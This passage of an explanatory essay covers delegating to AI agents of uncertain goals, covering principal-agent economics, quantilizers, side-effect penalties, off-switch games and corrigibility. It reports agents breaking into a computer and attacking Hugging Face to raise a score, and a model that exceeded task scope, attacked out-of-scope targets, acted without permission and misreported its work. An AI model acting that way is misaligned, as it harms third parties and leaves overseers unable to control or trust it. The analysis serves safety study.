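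The agents also put some limits on how they pursued their aims. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but asked the group first. It dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative, even though both were using a computer that the group had broken into. Such cases were rare, but they don't fit the idea of an agent that will do anything for a score.

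An investigator could separate these accounts by changing the situation and seeing what the agents did. The investigator could give them exercises they could solve, tell them how the scorer really worked, or let them find the messages after they had finished their own task. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's records are good evidence of what the agents were trying to do that week, but they cover only one set of circumstances, which is too little to establish what the agents' goals were.

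## When is it reasonable to delegate to an agent whose goals are uncertain?

METR's investigators couldn't establish the goals of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even with far more evidence about them than a patient ever has about her surgeon. Yet patients let surgeons operate, and people trust lawyers, accountants and employees whose minds they know only slightly, and it mostly goes well. If delegation required knowledge of a whole mind, nobody could delegate anything. So perhaps the limits on outside knowledge matter much less than the three-step argument suggests.

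The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have written a lot about the principal-agent problem, in which an agent has its own interests and knows things that the principal doesn't. According to Hanson, this research has not shown that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. The agents in economists' models usually reason perfectly, yet the principal's losses are still modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off choosing more capable people.

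Edward V was England's twelve-year-old king when his uncle and protector took the throne from him in 1483. His case shows what can happen when nobody can hold the agent to the agreement, though one case doesn't show how child monarchs do on average. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replies to Hanson that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so the reassurance depends on institutions or rivals that can stop them. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, add that most of the models assume a principal who knows every action open to the agent. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The literature therefore offers little evidence about agents that can surprise their principals, so it doesn't show that such agents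 are dangerous either.

### What supports trust in people

A patient has several reasons to trust her surgeon that don't require her to read his mind. One is that he is human, so she can guess that he would hate to kill somebody. This is a much weaker reason to trust a language model, which may be able to describe a horror of killing without feeling it.

The surgeon may also have done the operation 500 times. An AI system can build a longer record much faster, but that record belongs to one version of the system, and some of it may come from tests that the system recognised as tests. Results can also depend on the principal. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) cites a finding by Imas and colleagues that people differ greatly in how well they can state their preferences to an AI agent, and that this affects how well the agent's decisions turn out for them. An assistant that served Ana's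 articulate colleague well might do worse for Ana.

Limiting an agent to a narrow task carries over better to AI systems. The surgeon gets access to the patient's knee but not to her bank account. Software can restrict an AI system's access in the same way, although the Hugging Face attack shows that such restrictions can fail.

A careless surgeon can lose his licence and his savings. With an AI system, any penalty falls on the company that built or used it, which doesn't necessarily give the system itself a reason to be careful. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that responsibility becomes hard to trace when AI agents pass a task from one to another.

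Finally, the patient can go to a different surgeon. Switching to another company's AI system may be even easier, but a hospital that replaces one copy of a model with another is still delegating to the same agent.

### Accuracy, values and reach

Since only some of these supports carry over, a principal needs a way to decide how much to delegate. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, base the decision on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. For example, people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' better judgement makes up for the difference in interests.

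Their simplest example has two possible states of the world and two bets, which we can turn into a choice between flats. One flat is sound and the other is damp, and Ana thinks each is equally likely to be the sound one. Renting the sound flat is worth 1 to her and renting the damp one −1, so if she chooses alone, either flat is worth 0 on average. Her assistant shares her values and knows more about buildings. If the first flat is sound, the assistant will be 80 per cent sure of it, and if the second is sound, it will be 90 per cent sure of that. It therefore picks the sound flat in both cases, and delegation is worth

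$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1.$$

Would Ana be wise to let the assistant make all her decisions? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and worked out exactly what it requires when the two share the same values. Ana must have what they call total trust. For every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

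$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{Ana}}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{assistant}}[X] \ge t\big] \ge t.$$

Ana has total trust in the assistant if, on learning only that its estimate of something was at least $t$, her own estimate would also be at least $t$. Dorst and colleagues prove that she has total trust if and only if, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the assistant decide as by deciding herself.

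An example illustrates part of the proof. Suppose the assistant estimates rents in round hundreds and is too optimistic, so that when it expects a spare room to bring in at least £1,000 a month, Ana expects only £900. She can either let the room or take a fixed £999. The assistant will let the room whenever its estimate is £1,000 or more, and in those cases she will get £900 on average, so she would do better to take the fixed sum herself. One systematic error like this is enough to rule out handing over every decision.

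Hardly anyone trusts anyone else completely. As Dorst and colleagues remark, you rely on the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Herrmann and colleagues therefore distinguish universal delegation, which covers any decision, from context-specific delegation, which covers particular kinds of decision or the mix of decisions the principal expects to face.

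### When the agent's values may differ

Universal delegation is even harder if Ana is also unsure what the assistant values. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she can then hand over every decision only if learning the assistant's beliefs and values would lead her to agree with it. Specifically, if learning them would make her prefer one action to another, the assistant must prefer it too. And if the assistant thinks one event is more likely than another, learning them must lead her to think the first is at least as likely as the second.

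This has to hold for every combination of beliefs and values that Ana considers possible, however improbable. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the assistant wants the opposite of what she wants. Ana knows that she would rather not set fire to her flat. The assistant can't improve on a decision she is certain to get right, and there is a tiny chance that it will get it wrong, so she should keep that decision. No real agent, human or artificial, could pass this test. The theorem gives her a reason not to delegate everything, but it doesn't imply that she should delegate nothing.

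The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the possible decisions include some very contrived ones, such as choices that matter only if the agent has a particular set of values. (The assistant in the example of the two flats doesn't meet the first assumption. If it knew its own opinion for certain and understood the pattern, it could work out which flat was sound.)

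Delegation is much easier to justify when it covers only a limited set of decisions. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, slightly adapted, Ana will be offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. The assistant will put it at either 60 or 40 per cent, but she considers the assistant far too cautious and thinks it will certainly rain if the forecast is 60 and certainly won't if it is 40. If the ticket costs 50p, she expects the assistant to buy it only when it is going to rain, which gains her 25p on average, while deciding alone gains her nothing. Whatever the price, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding alone, even though she disagrees with both of the assistant's possible forecasts.

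If the ticket costs 90p, however, the assistant will never buy it. Ana would do better to ask for the forecast and decide for herself, because she would buy whenever the assistant said 60 and gain 5p on average. *Local Trust* makes the same point about doctors. A doctor's estimate may be better than the patient's, but the patient may do better still by combining it with what she knows of her own medical history.

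### How reach changes the answer

Suppose now that there is a probability $p$ that the assistant's values are the reverse of Ana's, so that it knowingly picks the damp flat. Dorst and colleagues describe an adviser with the same effect, one whose opinions always favour the wrong answer, and letting that adviser decide is worth −1. Extending the example of the two flats in this way, delegation is worth

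$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-1) = 1 - 2p.$$

Delegating is better than choosing alone as long as $p$, the probability that the assistant is malicious, is below one half. Even a 40 per cent chance of malice is acceptable here, because the worst the assistant can do is rent her a damp flat, and she might well have rented one herself.

If the assistant can also sign contracts and move money, its wider reach might let a reversed assistant cause a loss of $L$ instead of 1. Delegation is then worth $(1-p) - pL$, which is positive only if

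$$p < \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

| Loss a reversed assistant could cause ($L$) | Delegation pays if $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the same evidence about an assistant can be more than enough for one job and far too little for another.

A loyal assistant can also achieve more if it has wider reach. If it could gain Ana 10 instead of 1, the limit for $L = 99$ would rise from 1 per cent to $10/109$, or about 9 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with boxes that contain uncertain sums of money. The principal can open any of three boxes, and the agent can open those and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if it looks worthwhile. If each faces a random box from those they can open, the principal gets 0.67 on average and the agent 1.9, so she would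 gain by delegating even if the agent kept 1 as a fee. She would gain even from an agent that was trying to harm her, if its worst option were better than her best.

Herrmann and colleagues' general rule for such comparisons scores each side on its losses and gains, but it counts a missed win as a loss even when turning the gamble down was sensible. Suppose the agent could also take a gamble with equal chances of winning 50 and losing 100. It would rightly decline and lose nothing, but its score would get worse. This problem doesn't arise when both sides face the same gambles, because they then compare only the losses, and the sensible choice never has the larger expected loss. When the two sides have different gambles available, comparing average results is safer.

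### What economists have learned about biased agents

Economists have compared delegation with its alternatives since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. Many of their models assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. According to Herrmann and colleagues, a 1997 paper by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole shows that delegation becomes attractive when the agent is informed and aligned. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating with asking for advice, and finds that the principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. When she asks for advice instead, an adviser who expects her to discount what he says has a reason to exaggerate, so she discounts it further and loses some of what he knows.

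An example with made-up numbers shows how an agent's bias trades off against the delegator's uncertainty. An investor wants to put the right share of her savings into the stock market, but as far as she knows, that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Her loss is the square of the number of percentage points by which she misses. If she guesses 50, her average loss is about 833. If she delegates to a fund manager who knows the right share but always adds 10 points, her loss is 100. Delegating to him is better than guessing as long as his bias is below about 29 points.

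Suppose the principal doesn't know the manager's bias. Out of every 100 managers, 99 have none, and one would borrow heavily to invest 300 points too much. The average bias is only 3 points, and a known bias of 3 points would give her a loss of just 9. Yet the average loss from hiring a manager at random is $0.01 \times 300^2 = 900$, which is worse than guessing. A principal who is unsure of an agent's bias needs to know how bad the worst cases could be, which the average bias can hide.

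One remedy, drawn from Holmström's models, is to restrict the options the agent may choose from. If the investor forbids borrowing, the worst the reckless manager can do is put all the investor's savings into shares. The average cost of hiring at random falls from 900 to about 33, and the other 99 managers lose no option they need. The investor has learned nothing more about any manager's goals, but hiring one is now clearly better than guessing.

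Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that a principal who is unsure of an expert's bias may do best to ask for advice rather than delegate, in contrast to Dessein's result. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, reached a similar conclusion for a principal who has information of her own, as Ana did about the cautious forecasts. A leader who is unsure how biased her better-informed adviser is can also have reason to consult a loyal but less informed one (Park and Squintani 2025).

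These results don't transfer directly to AI. Carlier and Davidson stress that a small change in the models' assumptions can change the best arrangement. Still, the results suggest that a principal can use an agent without trusting it completely.

### Dividing a task so that people can check the results

A principal can also depend less on the agent's goals by checking its work. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a principal delegates a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If no one can, she divides the task into smaller parts until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test for a piece of code. The researchers also want stricter control over actions that are hard to undo. For example, an agent might be allowed to draft an email but not to send it.

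In the calculation above, suppose that a reversed assistant could cause a loss of 99, but that a check stops nine out of ten harmful actions before they do damage. The average loss from such an assistant falls to 9.9, and the highest acceptable $p$ rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. A tenfold increase in what a loyal assistant could gain would raise the highest acceptable $p$ by the same amount. But the figure for the check assumes that the assistant can't tell which actions the check will miss, and a capable one might be able to.

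Some tasks are also hard to divide. Tomašev and colleagues give the examples of designing an appealing logo and doing open-ended research. Ana's assistant could prove that a flat has two bedrooms, costs less than her limit and has no damp, but she might still hate living there. Checking also takes time and money, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that this could make a human the cheaper choice for tasks with serious consequences.

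### How far can a principal rely on the calculation?

The framework assumes that both sides maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds, and that an AI system may have circular preferences or goals that shift with the context. They argue that if broad delegation is difficult with consistent and transparent agents, it must be harder with opaque ones. That is reasonable for universal delegation, but it needn't hold for a single task. An assistant whose goals were so muddled that it picked a flat at random would be worth 0 to Ana, which is better than one that consistently worked against her.

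A more serious difficulty is estimating $p$. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire by counting houses that burned down, but nobody has a large number of similar AI systems with known goals to count. Tests can raise or lower the estimate, but only with assumptions about how a system with bad goals would behave in them. Suppose that, after testing, reasonable people put $p$ anywhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent. If the possible loss is 99, the limit of 1 per cent falls inside that range, and they will disagree about whether to delegate. Reducing the possible loss to 5 raises the limit to about 17 per cent, so they can all agree to delegate. It may therefore be more productive to reduce the damage the agent could do than to argue about the exact value of $p$.

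The calculation also considers only one agent at a time. A firm with 100 employees, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, should expect about one disloyal employee, whom the others may notice. If the firm instead uses 100 copies of one model that has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, there is a 99 per cent chance that every copy is loyal and a 1 per cent chance that none is. The average number of disloyal agents is the same, but if the model is disloyal, no loyal copy remains to raise the alarm. Using copies to check one another has the same problem. The chance that three independent reviewers are all disloyal is one in a million, but for three copies it is one in a hundred. Tomašev and colleagues warn about this kind of correlated failure, which they link to a "cognitive monoculture".

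Copies of a model don't always act alike. One agent stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, but hundreds of others joined in. Hanson lists hidden actions and easy coordination between agents among the things that make delegation harder. So even if he is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent more troublesome, the literature he relies on gives principals a reason to be more careful with many copies of one model than with the same number of people.

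## Can an optimiser be made to limit itself?

A limit imposed from outside, such as an investor's ban on borrowing by a fund manager, works only while somebody enforces it. Designers of AI systems have also tried to build limits into the way a system chooses. Such a system might search less hard for the best action, avoid changing things it has no need to change, or wait for permission when a person might know better. To build in a limit like this, the designer doesn't have to state everything people want, but does have to supply something else, such as a record of safe behaviour or a competent judge.

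### Picking a good action instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the likelihood that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they score on the stated goal, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$, and picks from those at random.

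In Ana's search for a flat, one listing in a thousand was a fraud, and the frauds always looked cheapest. An assistant that took the cheapest of 5,000 listings would pick a fraud about 99.3 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with $q$ = 10 per cent would pick at random from the cheapest 500. About five of those would be frauds, so the risk of picking one would be about 1 per cent. That is ten times the risk of picking at random from all the listings, but Ana would almost always get a cheap flat.

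The tenfold increase is the most that can happen with this $q$. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total trusted probability of $q$, so to make their probabilities add up to one, the quantilizer divides each by $q$. It never picks the others. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the result as $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

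$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. If one trusted action in 10,000 causes a disaster and $q$ is 1 per cent, the chance of a disaster is at most 1 per cent. This limit holds for any disaster, however badly the stated goal measures it, so nobody has to list the possible harms. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The apple you take is very likely to be safe even if you haven't inspected any.

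Language-model developers often use a similar method called best-of-N sampling. A model writes $N$ answers, and the developer uses the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $N$, so its chance of being chosen is at most $N$ times its chance of being written in a single attempt. This is the same bound with $q = 1/N$. A larger $N$ produces more unusual answers, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that the method is vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers. The paper's remedy is to lower the score of any answer the reward model is uncertain about.

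Developers also commonly restrain a model during training with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, on average, from those of an earlier version. Because the measure is an average, the penalty can stay small even when one action becomes far more likely than a quantilizer would allow. Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.013, because the model still rarely gives that answer. If the reward model wrongly scores the answer at a million, the average reward rises by about 1,000. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1 per cent couldn't make the answer more likely than one in ten million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail in this way when extreme errors in the reward are not rare enough. Capping the reward prevents this failure. Without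 a cap, whether the model learns to exploit such errors depends on how training goes.

### What the trusted distribution has to supply

A quantilizer's safety depends on the safety of the actions it starts from. If one trusted action in 100 caused a disaster, a $q$ of 1 per cent would bound the chance of disaster at 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

A designer also usually has only a model that predicts a trusted person's actions, not the true distribution of those actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such a model may not restrain an advanced agent. A predictor that properly accounts for uncertainty about what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and an optimiser can search for exactly those actions. Cohen and colleagues accept that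 current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though they found signs of the problem when they trained a language model. They suggest replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The bound also covers only hidden harm, not the loss of hidden benefits. Suppose that one trusted action in 1,000 has a hidden harm of 1,000 and another in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 1,000. These effects cancel out on average, so the trusted behaviour looks harmless. But if only the harmful actions score well on the stated goal, a quantilizer keeps those and discards the others. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there is a limit to how far an action's score on the stated goal can fall below its true value. If the score could be too low or too high by any amount, only imitating the trusted behaviour has a guarantee.

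Carey tested quantilizers in three simulations, using recorded human play as the trusted behaviour. In one, a hopping robot's stated goal was to lean forward, while its true score depended on staying up and moving along. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had better true scores than the optimisers in all three simulations. However, only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task, with $q$ = 1 per cent, did substantially better than imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory's guarantee for quantilizing applied.

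Quantilizing is harder for long tasks. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and a trusted person would take each one independently one time in a thousand. The person would then carry out the whole plan one time in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with $q$ = 1 per cent can make every step a hundred times as likely, so the plan could happen one time in a thousand. If it chose a whole plan at once, the plan would happen at most one time in ten million. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* shows how to choose a whole policy in this way. But the designer then needs a trusted distribution of whole policies, and people have far more experience of ordinary steps than of complete long plans.

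Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening optimisation probably isn't worthwhile, because it makes a system worse at planning good actions as well as bad ones. It favours limiting how far ahead the system is trained to optimise. In work it cites by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training might teach the model to write tests that are easy to pass. With short-sighted training, the model is rewarded for its tests only if an overseer approves of them, and the program's later success doesn't affect that reward. The model therefore has no incentive to write easy tests so that its program will pass, but the overseer has to be able to recognise good tests.

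### Penalising side effects

The robot that carried boxes knocked over a vase because its reward didn't mention vases. A designer could add a penalty for every breakable object, but the list would never be complete. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2020, uses a general sign of damage instead. The designer picks a varied set of $k$ auxiliary aims, which needn't be things that anyone wants, and measures how well the robot could achieve each of them. If $V_i(a)$ is how well it could achieve aim $i$ after action $a$, and $V_i(\varnothing)$ how well after doing nothing, the penalty is

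$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|V_i(a) - V_i(\varnothing)\big|.$$

Suppose the auxiliary aims are arranging flowers, crossing the room barefoot and reaching the charger, and that the robot could achieve each of them perfectly if it did nothing:

| Auxiliary aim | After doing nothing | After breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing the room barefoot | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
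| Reaching the charger | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is the average change, about 0.43. If delivering the box earns 1 by the direct route and 0.9 by a detour, the robot gets about 0.57 for going straight through the vase and 0.9 for walking round it. It takes the detour without any information about what Ana thinks of vases. The formula penalises gains as well as losses, so it would also penalise a robot for acquiring a master key it didn't need.

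The designer still has to decide how much weight to give the penalty. If the weight were less than about a quarter of its value in this example, the robot would break the vase, and if it were very high, the robot might do nothing useful. The robot also incurs no penalty for damage that doesn't affect any of the auxiliary aims. If it replaced a vase that had belonged to Ana's grandmother with an identical one from a shop, the penalty would be zero.

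It is harder to choose the baseline, which is what the action is compared with. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot is penalised for every change, including changes other people make, so it has a reason to stop Ana from moving the furniture. The designer could instead use the room as it would have been if the robot had never acted. But suppose the robot's job is to catch a vase falling off a shelf. The vase would have broken without the robot, so once the robot has received its reward for the catch, it can reduce the penalty by smashing the vase.

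Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves this problem, because once the robot is holding the vase, doing nothing leaves it whole. But for a car at 70 miles an hour, doing nothing may mean leaving the road, so steering to avoid a crash would count as a large side effect. No baseline is neutral, because someone has to make another normative assumption about which course of events counts as normal.

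### Deferring to someone who may know better

A system can also limit itself by letting a person stop it. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to study when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

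Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4.$$

If the person always judges correctly, she lets the good action go ahead and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision gives the robot information it didn't have.

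This depends on how the robot interprets the person's decision. If it thought the person was equally likely to switch it off whether the action was good or bad, waiting could never be better than both of the other options. The robot has a reason to wait only if it treats being switched off as evidence that the action was bad.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$. Waiting is then worth

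$$0.8(1-\varepsilon) \times 10 + 0.2\,\varepsilon \times (-20) = 8 - 12\varepsilon,$$

which is more than 4 only while $\varepsilon$ is below one third. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume more realistically that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.) The same calculation with other probabilities shows what happens as the robot becomes surer of itself:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the person errs less often than |
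|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99.9 per cent confident would let only a nearly perfect judge stop it. Sometimes this is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is inefficient, according to the summary of their results in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about certainty in a different model, where a robot dealing with an imperfect human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

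The robot's confidence may also be misplaced. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that a robot performs worse when its model of a person leaves out features of the world that the person cares about. In the example above, suppose the action has an 80 per cent chance of being good, but the robot's model omits something and puts the chance at 99 per cent. If the person errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting is actually worth 7.4 and acting at once is worth 4. The robot calculates about 9.4 for waiting and 9.7 for acting, so it acts. Because the same mistake makes the robot overrate the action and treat the person's judgement as unnecessary, her off switch fails in the kind of case where she needs it.

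### When the machine and the person see different things

Even a loyal robot with an accurate model and a perfectly rational owner may have a reason not to wait. In the original game, the owner knows what the robot's action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side information the other lacks, and found that the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown.

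A made-up example shows why. Ana's assistant has found a flat and knows whether she could cancel the lease. Ana hasn't read the lease, but she knows whether her job is secure, which the assistant doesn't. There is a 50% chance that she could cancel the lease and, independently, a 50% chance that her job is secure. Renting the flat is worth 5 to Ana unless she can't cancel the lease and her job is insecure, in which case it is worth −10. The assistant can ask her for permission to rent it but can't tell her what it knows about the lease.

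If the assistant always asks, Ana should agree only when her job is secure. When it isn't, the flat is worth 5 or −10 with equal probability, or −2.5 on average, so she refuses. Always asking is therefore worth 2.5. If the assistant instead signs cancellable leases without asking and asks only about binding ones, the cancellable leases are worth 5 each. When it asks, Ana can infer that the lease is binding, so she agrees only if her job is secure, which is worth 2.5 on average. This policy is worth 3.75 overall, so the assistant serves her better by sometimes not asking.

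Letting the assistant say "you can cancel this one" would solve the problem here, since it could then always ask and still get her 3.75. But Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can also make the machine defer less, because it makes new joint strategies possible. An outside observer who saw the assistant sign without asking couldn't tell this arrangement from disloyalty.

### Making deference a requirement

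In an assistance game, the machine defers because it calculates that deferring serves the person, and it stops deferring when that calculation changes. This is weaker than self-constraint, which doesn't depend on such a calculation. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a stronger property called corrigibility. A corrigible agent shuts down when people press its shutdown button, and it doesn't prevent them from pressing the button or try to get it pressed. Any agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

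In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that an agent maximising a single ordinary reward can't meet all these conditions in every environment, because it will resist shutdown whenever it would get more reward by carrying on. He proposes scoring the agent separately on five things, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. He weights the scores so that an agent that acts without permission loses more on the first than it could gain on the other four. For side effects he uses a version of attainable utility preservation. In his basic model, doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the speeding car problem doesn't arise.

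Nayebi proves that in a game with one round, such an agent always waits for the person's decision, even if the person is unreliable and the two have different information. It would therefore let the toddler switch it off. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility doesn't by itself make an agent beneficial, since an agent that obeys an inattentive overseer can do great harm. His guarantee of benefit assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever, given the information that person has, its action would do more harm than good.

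His theorem for several rounds is narrower than it may look. It requires each safety margin to exceed the most that the agent's choice could change its total score in all later rounds, since otherwise it might break a rule now for the sake of the future. Call the discount factor $\gamma$ and the weights of the first four scores $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4$. By Nayebi's definitions, one of the margins is at most $\alpha_4$, while his figure for the later rounds is more than

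$$8\,\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, so the agent must care less than a ninth as much about the next step as about the present one. A useful assistant has to plan much further ahead than that. The one-round result doesn't have this problem, and a designer could apply it by having the agent consider each request for approval separately, much as short-sighted training does.

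The five scores also have to be measured. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy, for example, and accepts that the remaining risk of reward hacking depends on how good such measurements are. These measurements are proxies too, though five narrow proxies may be easier to improve than one meant to cover everything people want.

### How would anyone know that the system keeps to its limit?

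A principal who can't tell what an AI system wants can't assume that it will keep to a limit. Whether it will do so in untested situations also depends on its dispositions, which the principal has to infer from the same kinds of evidence used to infer its goals. Self-constraint may therefore seem only to replace one unanswerable question with another.

One reply is that a single narrow limit can be much easier to verify than a whole set of goals. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, a few lines of ordinary code can impose the limit by collecting the answers and choosing one. The network doesn't have to learn the limit, and an engineer can read the code. Evidence is still needed that the trusted distribution is safe, but not about the network's goals. Similarly, an auditor can check a log to see whether an assistant ever sent an email without approval, but no log records whether it gave enough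 weight to everything Ana cares about.

This reply is weaker when a system has to learn the limit in training. Checking for corrigibility also runs into the halting problem when an attacker may have altered the agent in any way, as Nayebi shows. He therefore checks only a fixed number of steps, which he argues is practical, but an agent that first misbehaves after those steps would pass.

A limit also helps less when the system has to interpret it. If an assistant is told to do only what the user authorised, a user who asks it to book a holiday has presumably authorised it to look up flights, but may not have authorised it to pay a deposit. To stay within the scope of a task, a system has to work out what people would have said about cases they didn't mention, which is the problem the limit was supposed to avoid.

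OpenAI had trouble with a limit of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. It had also improved, giving up less often when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

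The two could conflict. A model that stops at every obstacle will rarely exceed its authority, but it won't finish much. If it learns to get past obstacles, it may also get past the ones people put there on purpose. This is only a possible explanation, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause of the decline.

The case partly supports the idea that limits are easier to check than goals. OpenAI's testers could see that the model had gone beyond its task without determining its ultimate goal, and this was enough for a decision about the release. But passing the tests would have been much weaker evidence, since the model might have passed only because it recognised them. Its inaccurate reports about its own work would also have made breaches harder for users to notice.

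The earlier GPT-6 Astra also went beyond its limits in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking exercises, and it completed attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Astra made some of these attacks after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have acted this way partly because it suspected it was in a simulation.

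Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, would not find any of these limits sufficient. He argues that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer, never completely safe. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a program as simple as one for noughts and crosses. He may be right that no limit will ever come with a complete guarantee. But his claim that partial safety doesn't exist where humanity's survival is at stake is much harder to accept. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would be worth a great deal, even if 1 per cent were still too high to justify going ahead.

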